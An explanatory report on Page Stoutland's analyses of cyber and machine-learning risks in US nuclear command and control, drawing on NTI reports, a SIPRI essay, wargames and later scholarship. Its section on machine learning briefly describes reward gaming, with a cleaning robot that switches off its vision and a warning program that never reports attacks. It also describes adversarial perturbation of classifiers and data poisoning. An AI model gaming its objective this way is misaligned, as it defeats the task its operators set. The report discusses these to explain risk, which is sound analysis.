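# Page Stoutland on digital modernization of nuclear command and control and the risks of automation

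## Who is Page Stoutland, and what was being modernized?

Page Stoutland is a chemist and former national-laboratory manager who served as vice president for scientific and technical affairs at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Between 2018 and 2020, as the United States began to replace most of its nuclear forces, Stoutland argued, alone and with two NTI colleagues, that the new digital, networked and partly automated equipment could raise the risk of nuclear war by mistake. Stoutland worried that the government would connect the equipment to nuclear weapons before anyone had secured it or learned how it fails, but did not oppose the replacement itself.

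Stoutland was a laboratory chemist before working on nuclear command and control. After a bachelor's degree at St. Olaf College in Minnesota, a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and two postdoctoral years at Stanford, Stoutland went to Los Alamos National Laboratory and helped build an apparatus that measured chemical reactions over trillionths of a second. A one-year assignment in Washington on defenses against chemical and biological weapons then turned into four years, as Stoutland recalled in a staff profile for NTI, and led to a job directing the Department of Energy's Chemical and Biological National Security Program. Stoutland then spent ten years at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The biography on NTI's *Page Stoutland, Ph.D* page lists Stoutland's jobs there as director of strategy and head of the division for radiological and nuclear countermeasures.

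Stoutland joined NTI in 2010, at first on loan from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *NTI works to reduce danger of nuclear, bio and chemical weapons*, the laboratory's article about a talk to its staff, describes Stoutland as a Livermore employee seven months into an assignment at NTI. In a 2021 interview with NTI, Stoutland explained the move by saying that neither the government nor the laboratories were "particularly nimble".

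Former US senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001. It publishes research and also funds projects. In 2002 it committed $5 million to a deal that moved nearly 50 kilograms of poorly secured highly enriched uranium from an institute near Belgrade to Russia. NTI is an advocacy group as well as a research group, and its reports end in recommendations. It also has close ties to the people it advises. Ernest Moniz, its chief executive when Stoutland wrote the texts below, had been US secretary of energy.

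### The three texts

In an October 2017 op-ed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which NTI excerpted, Stoutland wrote that nations guard their nuclear systems more closely than anything else, but that a successful cyberattack on them "is possible and could be catastrophic".

The first longer text, *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), came out in September 2018. Samantha Pitts-Kiefer, a lawyer, directed NTI's program on global nuclear policy. The text drew on a study group that NTI had convened to find weak points in US nuclear systems and propose remedies. The group included a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, along with retired admirals, former officials and academic specialists. It met in September 2016 to decide whether the cyber threat deserved attention, and again in June 2017 to work through four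 scenarios.

Members commented on the draft, but taking part did not commit them to every point in it. The conclusion that technical defenses alone cannot give enough confidence in nuclear systems is therefore the authors' own, informed by experts. Citing it as the verdict of the generals and admirals on the membership list would be a mistake. Stoutland presented the findings at NTI's launch event the same month. NTI also presented the report in Moscow. In *Nuclear Weapons Vulnerable To Cyber Threats*, a commentary on that presentation, Yevgeny Pedanov quoted Stoutland as saying that any system with a digital component is vulnerable, including nuclear weapons.

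Stoutland alone wrote the second text, "Artificial intelligence and the modernization of US nuclear forces", a five-page essay in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), which Vincent Boulanin edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Stoutland asked where machine learning might be used in US nuclear forces, and judged that the benefits could be real but that the technology was still fragile. The essay draws on other people's research, official statements and press reports. Most of the essays in the volume grew out of talks at a SIPRI workshop in May 2018, so this one probably took shape before the cyber report appeared, although it was published later.

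The third text, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, from November 2020, has the most data. Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020) reviewed the government's budget requests for fiscal years 2020 and 2021, identified 46 programs that were part of the nuclear modernization or related to it, and recorded which mentioned digital or automated parts. They also interviewed 17 specialists. Almost nine in ten of the programs involved new digital components.

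The report acknowledges gaps in that count. Many command-and-control projects do not appear in the budget as separate programs, so the count includes little about the part of the system that matters most to the argument. The Department of Energy also publishes less than the armed services do. Erin Dumbacher, then a senior program officer at NTI, is the report's first author and was the sole author of a 2021 War on the Rocks article on the same research. Dumbacher deserves at least as much credit as Stoutland for this part of the work.

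All three texts rely on unclassified sources. Dumbacher and Stoutland told their interviewees this at the start of each conversation, and Stoutland notes in the SIPRI essay that the technical details of the US command network are not public. These sources can show what the government planned to buy and what has gone wrong in comparable systems, but not how well any particular nuclear system is defended today.

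### How US nuclear forces work

The United States can deliver nuclear weapons in three ways, together called the triad. Submarines armed with ballistic missiles are the most likely to survive a surprise attack because they are hard to find. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) can launch from silos on land within minutes of an order, but an enemy knows where the silos are. Bombers take longer to arrive, but leaders can move them in a crisis as a visible signal.

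Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, command posts, networks and procedures that link warning of an attack, the president, and the triad. It has more than 250 components, some highly classified and some simple phone lines, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology. The armed services added pieces over six decades as new threats and weapons appeared, and nobody designed the system as a whole.

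In a missile attack, the network's infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rockets within minutes of liftoff. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then track the missiles in mid-flight, providing a second, independent reading. These satellites and radars, along with the ground systems that process their data, make up early warning. Officers would assess the sensor data and brief the president, who must approve any launch. If the president ordered one, command posts on the ground or in the air would send the formal launch instruction, called an Emergency Action Message, to crews in silos, submarines and bombers.

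By 1957 the Soviet Union had an ICBM that could reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. Detection, assessment and transmission each take up part of that time, leaving the president only minutes to decide. Because the silos might not survive an attack, the United States keeps the option of launch under attack, which means firing its missiles on warning, before the incoming strike lands. As Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out, no one can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The president may lose the ICBMs by waiting for certainty, but could start a nuclear war over a computer fault by launching too soon. Most of the submarines would still be able to retaliate hours later, which reduces the pressure to use the land-based missiles in time but does not remove it.

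Specialists call the basic requirement for NC3 "always/never". The weapons must always be ready if the president orders their use, even after bombs have destroyed part of the network, and must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. These requirements can conflict. A lock that opens only with a code stops a thief or a rogue officer from using a weapon, but it can also fail when a genuine order arrives. Dumbacher and Stoutland treat confidence that both requirements will be met as the foundation of deterrence, so they consider a loss of trust in the equipment dangerous even if no weapon is ever launched.

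### Equipment from the 1970s and 1980s

The United States had renewed its nuclear forces twice before, in the 1960s and the 1980s, and much of what it fielded in the 1980s was still in service in 2020. The dates below are those Dumbacher and Stoutland gave that year.

| Part of the triad | Equipment in service | First in service | Planned replacement | Expected from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 14 Ohio-class | 1984 | At least 12 Columbia-class | 2031 |
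| Land-based missiles | Minuteman III | 1970 | Ground Based Strategic Deterrent, now named Sentinel | 2028 |
| Bombers | B-52H and B-2A | 1960s and 1994 | At least 100 B-21 | Late 2020s |

The plans also covered warheads, warning satellites and NC3, where more than 150 existing systems needed either an overhaul or connections to the new weapons. In the SIPRI essay, Stoutland cited an estimate of more than $1 trillion over 30 years for the whole program, including over $40 billion for command and control and early warning. Some dates have since changed. Cortino and Murphy give 2029 for the first Sentinel missiles, and the Air Force now plans to keep flying the B-52 through 2050.

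The case for replacement was largely that the old equipment was wearing out. Ashton Carter, then secretary of defense, described it in 2016 as "a choice between replacing them or losing them". Minuteman III missiles, for instance, had started switching needlessly between their main and backup power supplies, and each switch put more wear on the parts. Dumbacher and Stoutland accepted this case and also accepted that the replacements would be digital, because that is what industry now makes.

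The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries Emergency Action Messages to commanders in the field, was the example that caught the public's attention. The military first deployed it in 1963. Well into the 2010s, it ran on an IBM Series/1 computer from the 1970s and stored data on floppy disks of the same era. It did not get modern solid-state storage until late 2019.

The floppy disk story can mislead, because floppy disks are digital too and the upgrade swapped one digital store for another. US nuclear forces have contained computers, and some automation, for decades. Modernization changes how much of the equipment depends on software and how many other systems it connects to. Stoutland made the same point in the 2021 interview with NTI, saying that newer systems have a larger "attack surface", meaning more places where an intruder could get in. Stoutland added that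 the government might have to consider going back to analog equipment for some functions.

### Digital, automated and machine-learning systems

Stoutland's claims make sense only if one keeps three kinds of technology apart, because each goes wrong in its own way.

A digital component stores or moves information in a form that computers can handle, but it does not necessarily make decisions. The B61-12, a refurbished gravity bomb, has a new tail kit with a guidance system. An aircraft needs a digital connection to the bomb to use the guidance; with an analog connection, it can only drop the bomb unguided. The pilot still chooses whether to release the weapon. The new risk comes from the digital connection, which could carry corrupted data or hostile code.

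Automation means that a machine performs a task by following fixed rules, without a person doing each step. In the SIPRI essay, Stoutland described it as largely if–then logic. The fix for the Minuteman power fault works this way. A new switching unit measures the incoming and standby power and changes over when needed. An engineer can write down the rules for such a device and test them one at a time. Dumbacher and Stoutland judged that a failure there could strain the missile's systems but would not affect the launch controls. But simple rules can also automate a dangerous task. Stoutland's own example of automation without machine learning was Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a retaliatory strike if the country's leaders were dead or out of reach.

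In machine learning, developers fit software to data instead of writing out its rules. To build a program that tells missiles from birds on radar, they would give an algorithm many past radar returns labeled with the right answers, and the algorithm would adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers matched the labels. The program would then apply those numbers to new returns. In the simplest case, linear regression, the program is a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, and training finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the examples. The result is easy to interpret. A neural network works on the same principle but has far more numbers, and even its developers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. The 2020 plans included machine learning in the ground system that would process data from the next generation of early-warning satellites.

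Every machine-learning system is also digital, so it has the security problems of digital equipment as well as its own. The budget data separate these categories less clearly than the definitions do. Dumbacher and Stoutland found that 11 of 46 programs included "automation or machine learning", which they listed in a single column. Many of the 11 were conventional automation of the power-switch kind, so 11 is an upper limit on the number of machine-learning programs in the plans they examined.

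## How could a cyberattack lead to nuclear use?

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argued that the government has to assume an intruder can get into any nuclear system with digital parts, and may already have done so. In their view, better technical defenses are worth having but cannot rule this out. They concluded that the United States has to change its nuclear policy and the way it deploys its forces so that a successful attack does less harm.

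They gave several reasons for assuming that intruders can get in. Upgrades keep adding digital parts, and much of the manufacturing happens outside secure plants. Nuclear systems also depend on things the military does not control, such as the electric grid, and an employee could let in hostile code on purpose or by accident. To show the limits of technical defense, they cited the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which concluded in 2013 that the United States "cannot be confident" that its critical information technology would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent.

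The Trump administration was less worried in its February 2018 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review. It acknowledged that potential adversaries were putting considerable effort into cyber weapons, but it described NC3 as "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that this could be at best "a point-in-time assessment". That is fair, since attackers keep improving, but it does not show that the assessment was wrong. The board's finding concerned critical information technology in general. In the passage they quote about the nuclear deterrent, the board only recommended that the Pentagon assess whether the deterrent would survive the worst cyberattacks, and nobody outside the government can tell what the result would have been.

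### Three risks and four scenarios

The 2018 report names three dangers. The first is miscalculation, a deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons based on false or misread information. The second is unauthorized use, meaning use without an order from the person legally entitled to give it. The third is a loss of confidence in the deterrent, which could damage strategic stability. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledged that these dangers are older than hacking, but argued that cyberattacks make them worse because the attacks are fast, hard to notice and hard to trace.

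As of 2018, nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system, so the study group worked through four hypothetical scenarios. The authors supported these with examples of past accidents and of attacks on other kinds of systems.

A cyberattack could lead to nuclear use by creating a false warning. In one scenario, during a crisis with Russia, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, show many incoming missiles. The president knows this could be spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a system false data that it accepts as real, but has only minutes and no way to find out. Accidents have produced similar warnings. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made NORAD's systems report an attack, and officers traced the error minutes before the president would have had to order retaliation. In 1983 the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflecting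 off clouds for five missiles. These accidents show that a warning system can convincingly report an attack that isn't happening, but not that an outsider could make it do so on demand.

**A cyberattack could cut communications.** Russian commanders who received a doubtful warning, for example, might be unable to reach their American counterparts to check it. An attack could also cut off a president from the military, or crews from their weapons. In 2010 the Air Force lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes because of a hardware failure, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought a cyberattack could have caused the same loss. They also cited a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which hackers blocked the power company's customer phone lines, and a computer worm that shut down safety displays at an Ohio nuclear power plant for five hours in 2003. Those were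 civilian networks, presumably with weaker protection than NC3.

An attacker could tamper with the supply chain by planting hostile code in a component before the military installs it. The code could make leaders doubt their weapons without ever running, and so could a false but believable claim to have planted it. If technicians found such code during a crisis, leaders would have to guess how far it had spread and whether an attack was about to follow. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, has warned about the trend toward foreign suppliers.

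**Cyber-assisted theft.** In this scenario, security systems fail at a European base that stores US bombs, and weeks later a weapon is found to be missing. The precedent is Incirlik Air Base in Turkey. During the 2016 coup attempt, the base lost power and the authorities detained its Turkish commander on suspicion of taking part. That account involves no hacking, so it is better evidence that a host country can lose control of a base than that a cyberattack could open a weapons vault. The authors considered a forged launch order less credible than their other scenarios, though they thought the risk might grow.

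### How spoofing weakens a warning

A worked example makes the false-warning problem easier to see. The numbers are illustrative and are not Stoutland's.

Suppose that the enemy attacks in 1 of every 1,000 crises, that sensors detect 99% of real attacks, and that faults produce a false alarm 1 time in 100,000. In a million such crises, the enemy would attack 1,000 times and the sensors would detect 990 of those attacks. Faults would produce about 10 false alarms. About 990 of every 1,000 warnings would therefore be real, so a president who saw one could be about 99% sure that an attack was under way.

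Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone spoofs an attack when none is under way. That produces about 1,000 more false warnings in the same million crises. The 990 real warnings are now mixed with about 1,010 false ones, and the chance that any one of them is real falls to about 50%. In symbols, if *f* is the chance of a false warning when there is no attack,

P(attack given a warning) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × *f*)

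With *f* = 0.00001 the answer is 0.99. With *f* = 0.00101 it is just under 0.50, even though the sensors detect missiles as well as before.

A president who still trusts warnings despite the spoofing, and launches on one, would have about an even chance of starting a nuclear war in response to a false alarm. But knowing about the spoofing may make a president hesitate over a real warning and lose the land-based missiles. An adversary could cause that hesitation without touching the system, because the president only has to believe that spoofing is possible.

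The result depends heavily on the invented spoofing figure. If spoofing were only as likely as a fault, at 1 in 100,000, a warning would still be 98% likely to be real. Spoofing makes a warning much less credible only when it is nearly as likely as an actual attack, or more likely. A real intruder would also have to fool both the satellites and the radars, or the computers that combine their data, which should lower the figure.

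### When conventional and nuclear forces share equipment

A cyberattack could also mislead its victim about the attacker's intended target. Nuclear and conventional forces share systems, which specialists call entanglement, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Dumbacher and Stoutland found in 2020 that nearly half of the modernization programs they reviewed would serve both kinds of forces. The new ground equipment for early warning, for instance, will process data from satellites that do more than spot nuclear launches, and the B-52 and B-21 can carry either kind of weapon. General John Hyten, then vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called NC3 and the military's planned network for joint operations "intertwined".

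Militaries have often attacked an enemy's communications early in a conventional war. If a satellite that carries conventional communications also carries orders to nuclear forces, its owner may take its loss as the start of a nuclear strike. Using one satellite for both saves money, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer noted that some countries may also do it hoping the nuclear role will deter attacks.

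In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) explained how such a misunderstanding might start. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had been a member of NTI's study group. Inadvertent escalation results from operations that nobody meant to be escalatory, and Acton described three ways hacking could add to it. The victim might mistake spying for an attack, because it takes time to work out what hostile code can do. Code meant for a conventional network might spread to a nuclear one. Or the victim might blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered intruders in its military networks and assumed that Iraq had sent them, but they were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

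A country that believes its opponent can hide a cyberattack may conclude that it is under attack even when it has found no evidence of one. Acton expected this fear to be strongest in countries that worry about losing their whole arsenal to a first strike, such as China and Russia. The United States has less reason to worry about that, but it might interpret interference with its early-warning systems as preparation for a nuclear attack. Its 2018 policy kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems. These risks exist even if the hacking does not work well, so the argument is harder to dismiss than one that assumes a highly skilled attacker.

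### Who could carry out such an attack?

Very few actors could carry out a cyberattack on nuclear command and control, according to Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*. An attacker would need long reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the particular system, rehearsals, and some idea of how its operators would respond when it failed. Stuxnet, malicious code that the United States and Israel reportedly used to damage Iranian centrifuges, took years to prepare, and a working nuclear arsenal should be a harder target than an enrichment plant. Lindsay thought that nonstate groups were unlikely to have much capability, and that a state would want nuclear weapons of its own as insurance before trying.

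Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought a nonstate group or some other third party was most likely to fake a missile attack. They expected a hostile state to blind the sensors before a real strike instead. If Lindsay is right, a faked attack is less likely, because the groups that would want one mostly lack the means and most states capable of it have little reason to try. A third country might still try it, or an intruder who was only spying might set off a false warning by mistake.

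Lindsay listed 21 ways in which hacking could raise the risk of nuclear escalation and judged four of them plausible. In the one that looked most dangerous, a country secretly disables its rival's command network. It cannot announce this, because the rival would repair the damage. It presses harder in the crisis, confident that the rival cannot retaliate, while the rival stands firm because it does not know that anything is wrong. The two could end up at war even though each is acting sensibly on what it knows. Lindsay considered all these scenarios very unlikely, but thought that even a small addition to the risk of nuclear war mattered.

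### What players did in wargames

No historical record shows how leaders react when they learn that someone may have hacked their nuclear forces. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer looked for evidence in a wargame, an exercise in which players act as leaders in a fictional crisis. They ran it between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included students, military officers, technologists, and nuclear and cyber specialists, and 71% were American.

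Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a fictional country facing an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in one group learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbor's ability to launch nuclear attacks, teams in another learned that the neighbor had the same weapon against them, teams in the third learned both, and teams in the fourth learned neither. The teams then wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions.

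| What the team learned | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Launched a nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It has the cyber weapon and is vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| It has the cyber weapon and is not vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| It is vulnerable and has no cyber weapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with the cyber weapon did. Each group had about 25 teams by then, so the percentages in the last column represent only a few teams, and the exact gap between 11% and 21% means little. The players' explanations are more informative. Among vulnerable players without the cyber weapon, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. No team cited fear of its own vulnerability in its written plan as a reason for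 a nuclear attack.

Players' confidence in the cyber weapon caused more trouble than their fear of the vulnerability. The researchers described both in nearly identical, hedged language, yet players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, more than 80% of the teams that had the weapon used it. About 30% of the teams without one wrote one into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams whose plans described attacks on the neighbor's nuclear forces, 39 included hacking its command system.

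Vulnerability did lead many teams to give launch authority to lower-level commanders, or to propose automating it, so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbor successfully attacked the command system, even without a nuclear strike. Acton had warned that fear of hacking might push real governments to delegate launch authority this way.

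These results count against the idea that a country which doubts its command system will rush to use its weapons while it can. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer had raised that possibility, though in the supply-chain scenario they called it the least likely outcome. But the players were volunteers in a three-hour game with no opponent to answer their moves, and they may have acted differently from a president in a real crisis. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, so that if it made no difference they could rule out weaker ones. The players faced a threat to their ability to launch, not a false report of incoming missiles, so the games did not test whether spoofing could lead to a mistaken launch.

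Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, quoted the 2018 report's sentence on the three risks as an example of the field's warnings, then complained that far too much of the literature rests on "unfounded hypotheses" about what attackers can do and how leaders would respond. The complaint applies to the 2018 report, which has expert judgment and analogies but no evidence on how leaders behave.

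Schneider argues that, because of how networks are laid out, the centers that combine sensor data are better targets than any one sensor among many, whose odd readings the system can detect and throw out. The attacks Schneider considers both most likely and most dangerous would alter the data in those centers until operators no longer trusted anything on their screens. With forces on alert and little time, that confusion could lead to accidental use. This argument is close to the worry about spoofing that Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer began with, and it is also theoretical. Schneider adds that, so far, people have tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

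### The remedies

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wanted nuclear-armed states to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear systems, starting with talks between the United States and Russia. They thought one-sided improvements could backfire, because a country that could not match them might feel less secure. They admitted that a pledge to leave shared command systems alone would be "essentially impossible to verify", but they still saw some use in a general norm. If states were known to respect it, the victim of an attack could more readily suspect a nonstate group and hold back from retaliating against a rival. However, the same assumption would also help a state that broke the norm avoid suspicion.

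Lindsay had little faith in such agreements, since hacking depends on deception and a promise not to deceive can help hide it. Acton agreed that nobody could verify one in the usual sense, but thought fear of being caught and of retaliation in kind might enforce it. He cited the 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by hacking, after which US counterintelligence officials reported less Chinese activity. Judging by the wargames, nuclear systems would be a harder case, because the temptation to steal trade secrets arises in peacetime, whereas the players used the cyber weapon more often as the crisis got worse.

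Separating nuclear from conventional systems would reduce entanglement, and the 2018 report offers it as an alternative to a pledge, but keeping out every unintended connection would take constant work. Schneider points out that separation could also make a deliberate first strike more tempting if the nuclear network depends on a few central hubs, because an attacker who knows exactly which network is nuclear can be surer of hitting it.

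The authors also recommended more varied equipment, including some that is not digital, so that a single flaw could not disable several systems at once. Schneider and colleagues gave another reason for variety, based on wargames in which the main danger was the attackers' confidence. They argued that a network with many separate routes would leave attackers less sure of success.

The remedy Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer put first was more decision time, the time between a warning and the last moment a leader can act on it. They wrote that it "may be the only way to compensate" for cyber risks to early warning. In the worked example, suppose the extra time allows a check that exposes nine in ten false warnings and never rejects a real one. That would leave about 100 false warnings and 990 real ones, raising the chance that a warning is real from 50% back to about 91%. The check would help equally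 whether a faulty chip or a hacker caused the false warnings, so its value does not depend on who is right about how hard these attacks are.

At the time, nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons were ready to launch within minutes, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggested that changing their alert status might be part of the answer. Members of the study group disagreed about a "decide under attack" option, in which a president would order a response that took effect only hours later. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer did not choose an option themselves, but asked the military to develop options that would give leaders more time and still let them retaliate.

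## What risks did Stoutland see in digital parts and machine learning?

In the 2019 essay for Boulanin's SIPRI volume, Stoutland argued that machine learning could make dangerous mistakes on its own and would also give attackers new ways to cause them. Stoutland did not want to ban it from nuclear forces. The benefits looked real and might "prove irresistible to developers and government sponsors", so Stoutland thought it was important to study the failures before the software went into service.

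### The argument in 2019

Stoutland thought machine learning had three likely uses. It might help early-warning radar software better distinguish missiles from aircraft and birds. It might help cruise missiles, which fly low and have to avoid hills and tall buildings, navigate and find their targets. It might also detect hostile code in the command network. The last use was partly a guess because the network's details are secret, but machine learning was already widely used against hostile code elsewhere.

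The stakes are highest in warning, where better sorting of signals could reduce false alarms and the chance of nuclear war by mistake. Stoutland cited a comparison of six algorithms in radar ornithology, the study of birds by radar, as evidence that machine learning can sort radar signals. This is weak evidence for a claim about missile attacks, because birds fly past radars every day and researchers can collect many examples and check the answers, but nobody has a recording of a large nuclear strike. Warning sensors do record real launches. A series of US warning satellites, first launched in 1970, detected Iraqi missiles in 1991 and has also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, according to Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. Software could learn from such data what one rocket looks like, but it would have to extrapolate to hundreds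 at once.

Stoutland objected mainly that machine learning is fragile. Software that does well on data like its training examples may fail on other data, and in 2019 nobody could say how far to trust a given system on such data. Small changes to a stop sign, for instance, had caused image software to identify it as something entirely different.

A simple example shows how small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. Suppose software multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values by a learned weight, adds the results, and reports a missile if the total is above zero. An adversary shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total. If the weights average 0.1 in size, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. A person would see almost no difference, but the answer may have changed from "no missile" to "missile".

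Stoutland pointed out that people had fooled such systems without seeing their code. They can do that by trying many inputs and watching how the system responds. An adversary couldn't practice as freely on an American warning system, which should make it a harder target than a commercial product. Another chapter in Boulanin's volume raises the possibility of data poisoning, in which the adversary corrupts the examples the software learns from.

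Software can also do exactly what its developers asked for and still be useless. Stoutland's example was a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision so that it sees no dirt. A warning program rewarded only for avoiding false alarms could score perfectly by never reporting an attack.

Stoutland doubted that officials would be comfortable acting on a warning from software whose workings nobody could describe simply. This would be a problem even if the software gave fewer false alarms overall. Officers could trace the false alarm of 1980 to a faulty chip, but a wrong answer from a neural network may come from thousands or millions of numbers acting together, with no faulty part to find.

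Stoutland compared the move to digital parts and machine learning with the growth of computer networks. The networks' developers did not foresee the security problems, and by the time these were obvious, critical systems already depended on networks that nobody could fully secure. The comparison supports Stoutland's advice about timing, because a component is much harder to replace once other systems depend on it, but it doesn't show that machine learning will go the same way. A nuclear launch also can't be undone, whereas society has lived with insecure networks because it can recover from most of their failures.

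### Machine learning since 2019

Machine learning has improved enormously since 2019, and the essay's examples are out of date, but the systems remain opaque. Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in technology and security, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that people generally cannot make sense of the inner workings of advanced systems. Lin added that machine learning finds correlations but needs other techniques to explain what causes them.

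A warning system also has to be right on every day of its service life, and proving that kind of reliability takes a lot of testing. Suppose that engineers want to be 95% confident that software gives a false alarm less than once in 100,000 cases. If *p* is that rate and *n* is the number of tests, all passed without a false alarm, they need

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, or roughly *n* = 3/*p*

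That comes to about 300,000 tests without a false alarm. The result also holds only if the tests resemble the cases the software will meet in service, and an adversary looking for an input that makes the software fail will choose one unlike the tests.

Better software would not prevent every false alarm, either. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working US warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. Lin points out that a realistic training tape contains the sensor data a real attack would produce, so an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Someone had to look beyond the data to catch the mistake. Machine learning may therefore reduce false alarms caused by misread signals, as Stoutland hoped, but not those caused by false data that matches a real attack.

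### What the 2020 study counted

The 2019 essay was about what the government might do with machine learning. A year later, Dumbacher and Stoutland used the budget requests and 17 interviews described earlier to find out what it planned to do. They broke down the 46 programs by service.

| Service | Programs with automation or machine learning | Programs with new digital parts |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 5 of 8 | all 8 |
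| Space Force | 2 of 6 | all 6 |
| Air Force | 4 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Department of Energy | none of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| All services | 11 of 46 (24%) | 41 of 46 (89%) |

The differences between services mean little because six or eight programs are too few for a reliable percentage, and the Department of Energy's zero may only reflect how little it publishes. Despite gaps in the count, the total for digital parts is reliable enough to show that nearly everything was changing. The timing made this more urgent, since none of the 38 military programs in research and development was in the first three of seven phases and 19 were in the last.

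A count of programs does not measure risk, though, because a backup power switch counts as much as a missile-warning system. Reliable machine learning could also be dangerous. Dumbacher and Stoutland describe a Navy project, which they list under acquisition and problem-solving, that uses machine learning to analyze underwater sound and could help locate an adversary's missile submarines in a crisis. Lin warns that a country able to find its rival's submarines might be more tempted to strike first.

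### A power switch and a warning system

Dumbacher and Stoutland used the Minuteman power switch as their example of a low-risk upgrade. That seems right for a single switch, but the Air Force planned to install the new unit at every Minuteman launch site, so all the sites would share any design flaw. Engineers would still have a good chance of finding the flaw because the switch follows fixed rules.

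Dumbacher and Stoutland's high-risk example was the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the ground system for the next generation of warning satellites. FORGE would use machine learning to process warning data quickly, replacing analysis that people still did partly by hand. It would also accept data from other sensors and run applications from many developers. An executive at Raytheon, the contractor, called this "a smartphone model". Supporters said faster processing would give the president more time to decide. Dumbacher and Stoutland acknowledged this but warned that a false alarm could be catastrophic if nobody could work out why it had happened. They asked at what point a person could or should check the software's reading.

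These two examples sit near opposite ends of a chart on which Dumbacher and Stoutland placed five kinds of upgrade by sophistication and risk. They labeled the chart an illustration, and it is based on judgment, not measurements. Lin's 2025 article gives a more explicit way to sort the cases, listing six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky. The table applies these conditions to predictive maintenance, which Lin recommends as a safer place to gain experience, and to missile warning. The answers for missile warning are this report's application of Lin's list, not Lin's own.

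| Condition that lowers the risk | Predicting which parts will fail | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Usually | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Only in part |
| People have time to check the output | Yes | Minutes at most |
| There is a clear right answer to test against | Yes, from maintenance records | For single launches, but not for a large attack |
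| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Depends on the design |
| Something can limit the damage from a failure | Yes, inspections and spare parts | Only if leaders can wait |

There is some evidence for using AI in maintenance. Dumbacher and Stoutland describe a Navy project that used sensor data to order fighter-jet parts before they were needed, which cut repair time by 45% and the number of parts ordered per repair by 40%. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control of the weapons. It could flag worrying information about people with access to them for someone else to review, or recognize an authorized person by the way they walk. These uses can fail too, for example by casting suspicion on a reliable officer, but there is normally time to correct the mistake.

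Software that plans nuclear strikes is harder to classify. US Strategic Command's planning network produces targeting options and shows their likely effects. Planners have time to check a plan made in peacetime, which satisfies one of Lin's conditions, but they would have much less time in a crisis. The military once asked contractors for an automated tool to suggest courses of action, but Dumbacher and Stoutland found that it never awarded the contracts.

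The satellites that FORGE was meant to serve are late. In 2020 the plan was to start launching them by 2025. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the contractor delivered the first payload in August 2024, 13 months behind schedule. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) put the first launch no earlier than March 2026, partly because other launches were ahead of it. When the Space Force announced in October 2026 that it had retired the last two satellites of the 1970s design, Albon described the service as still preparing to field the new generation.

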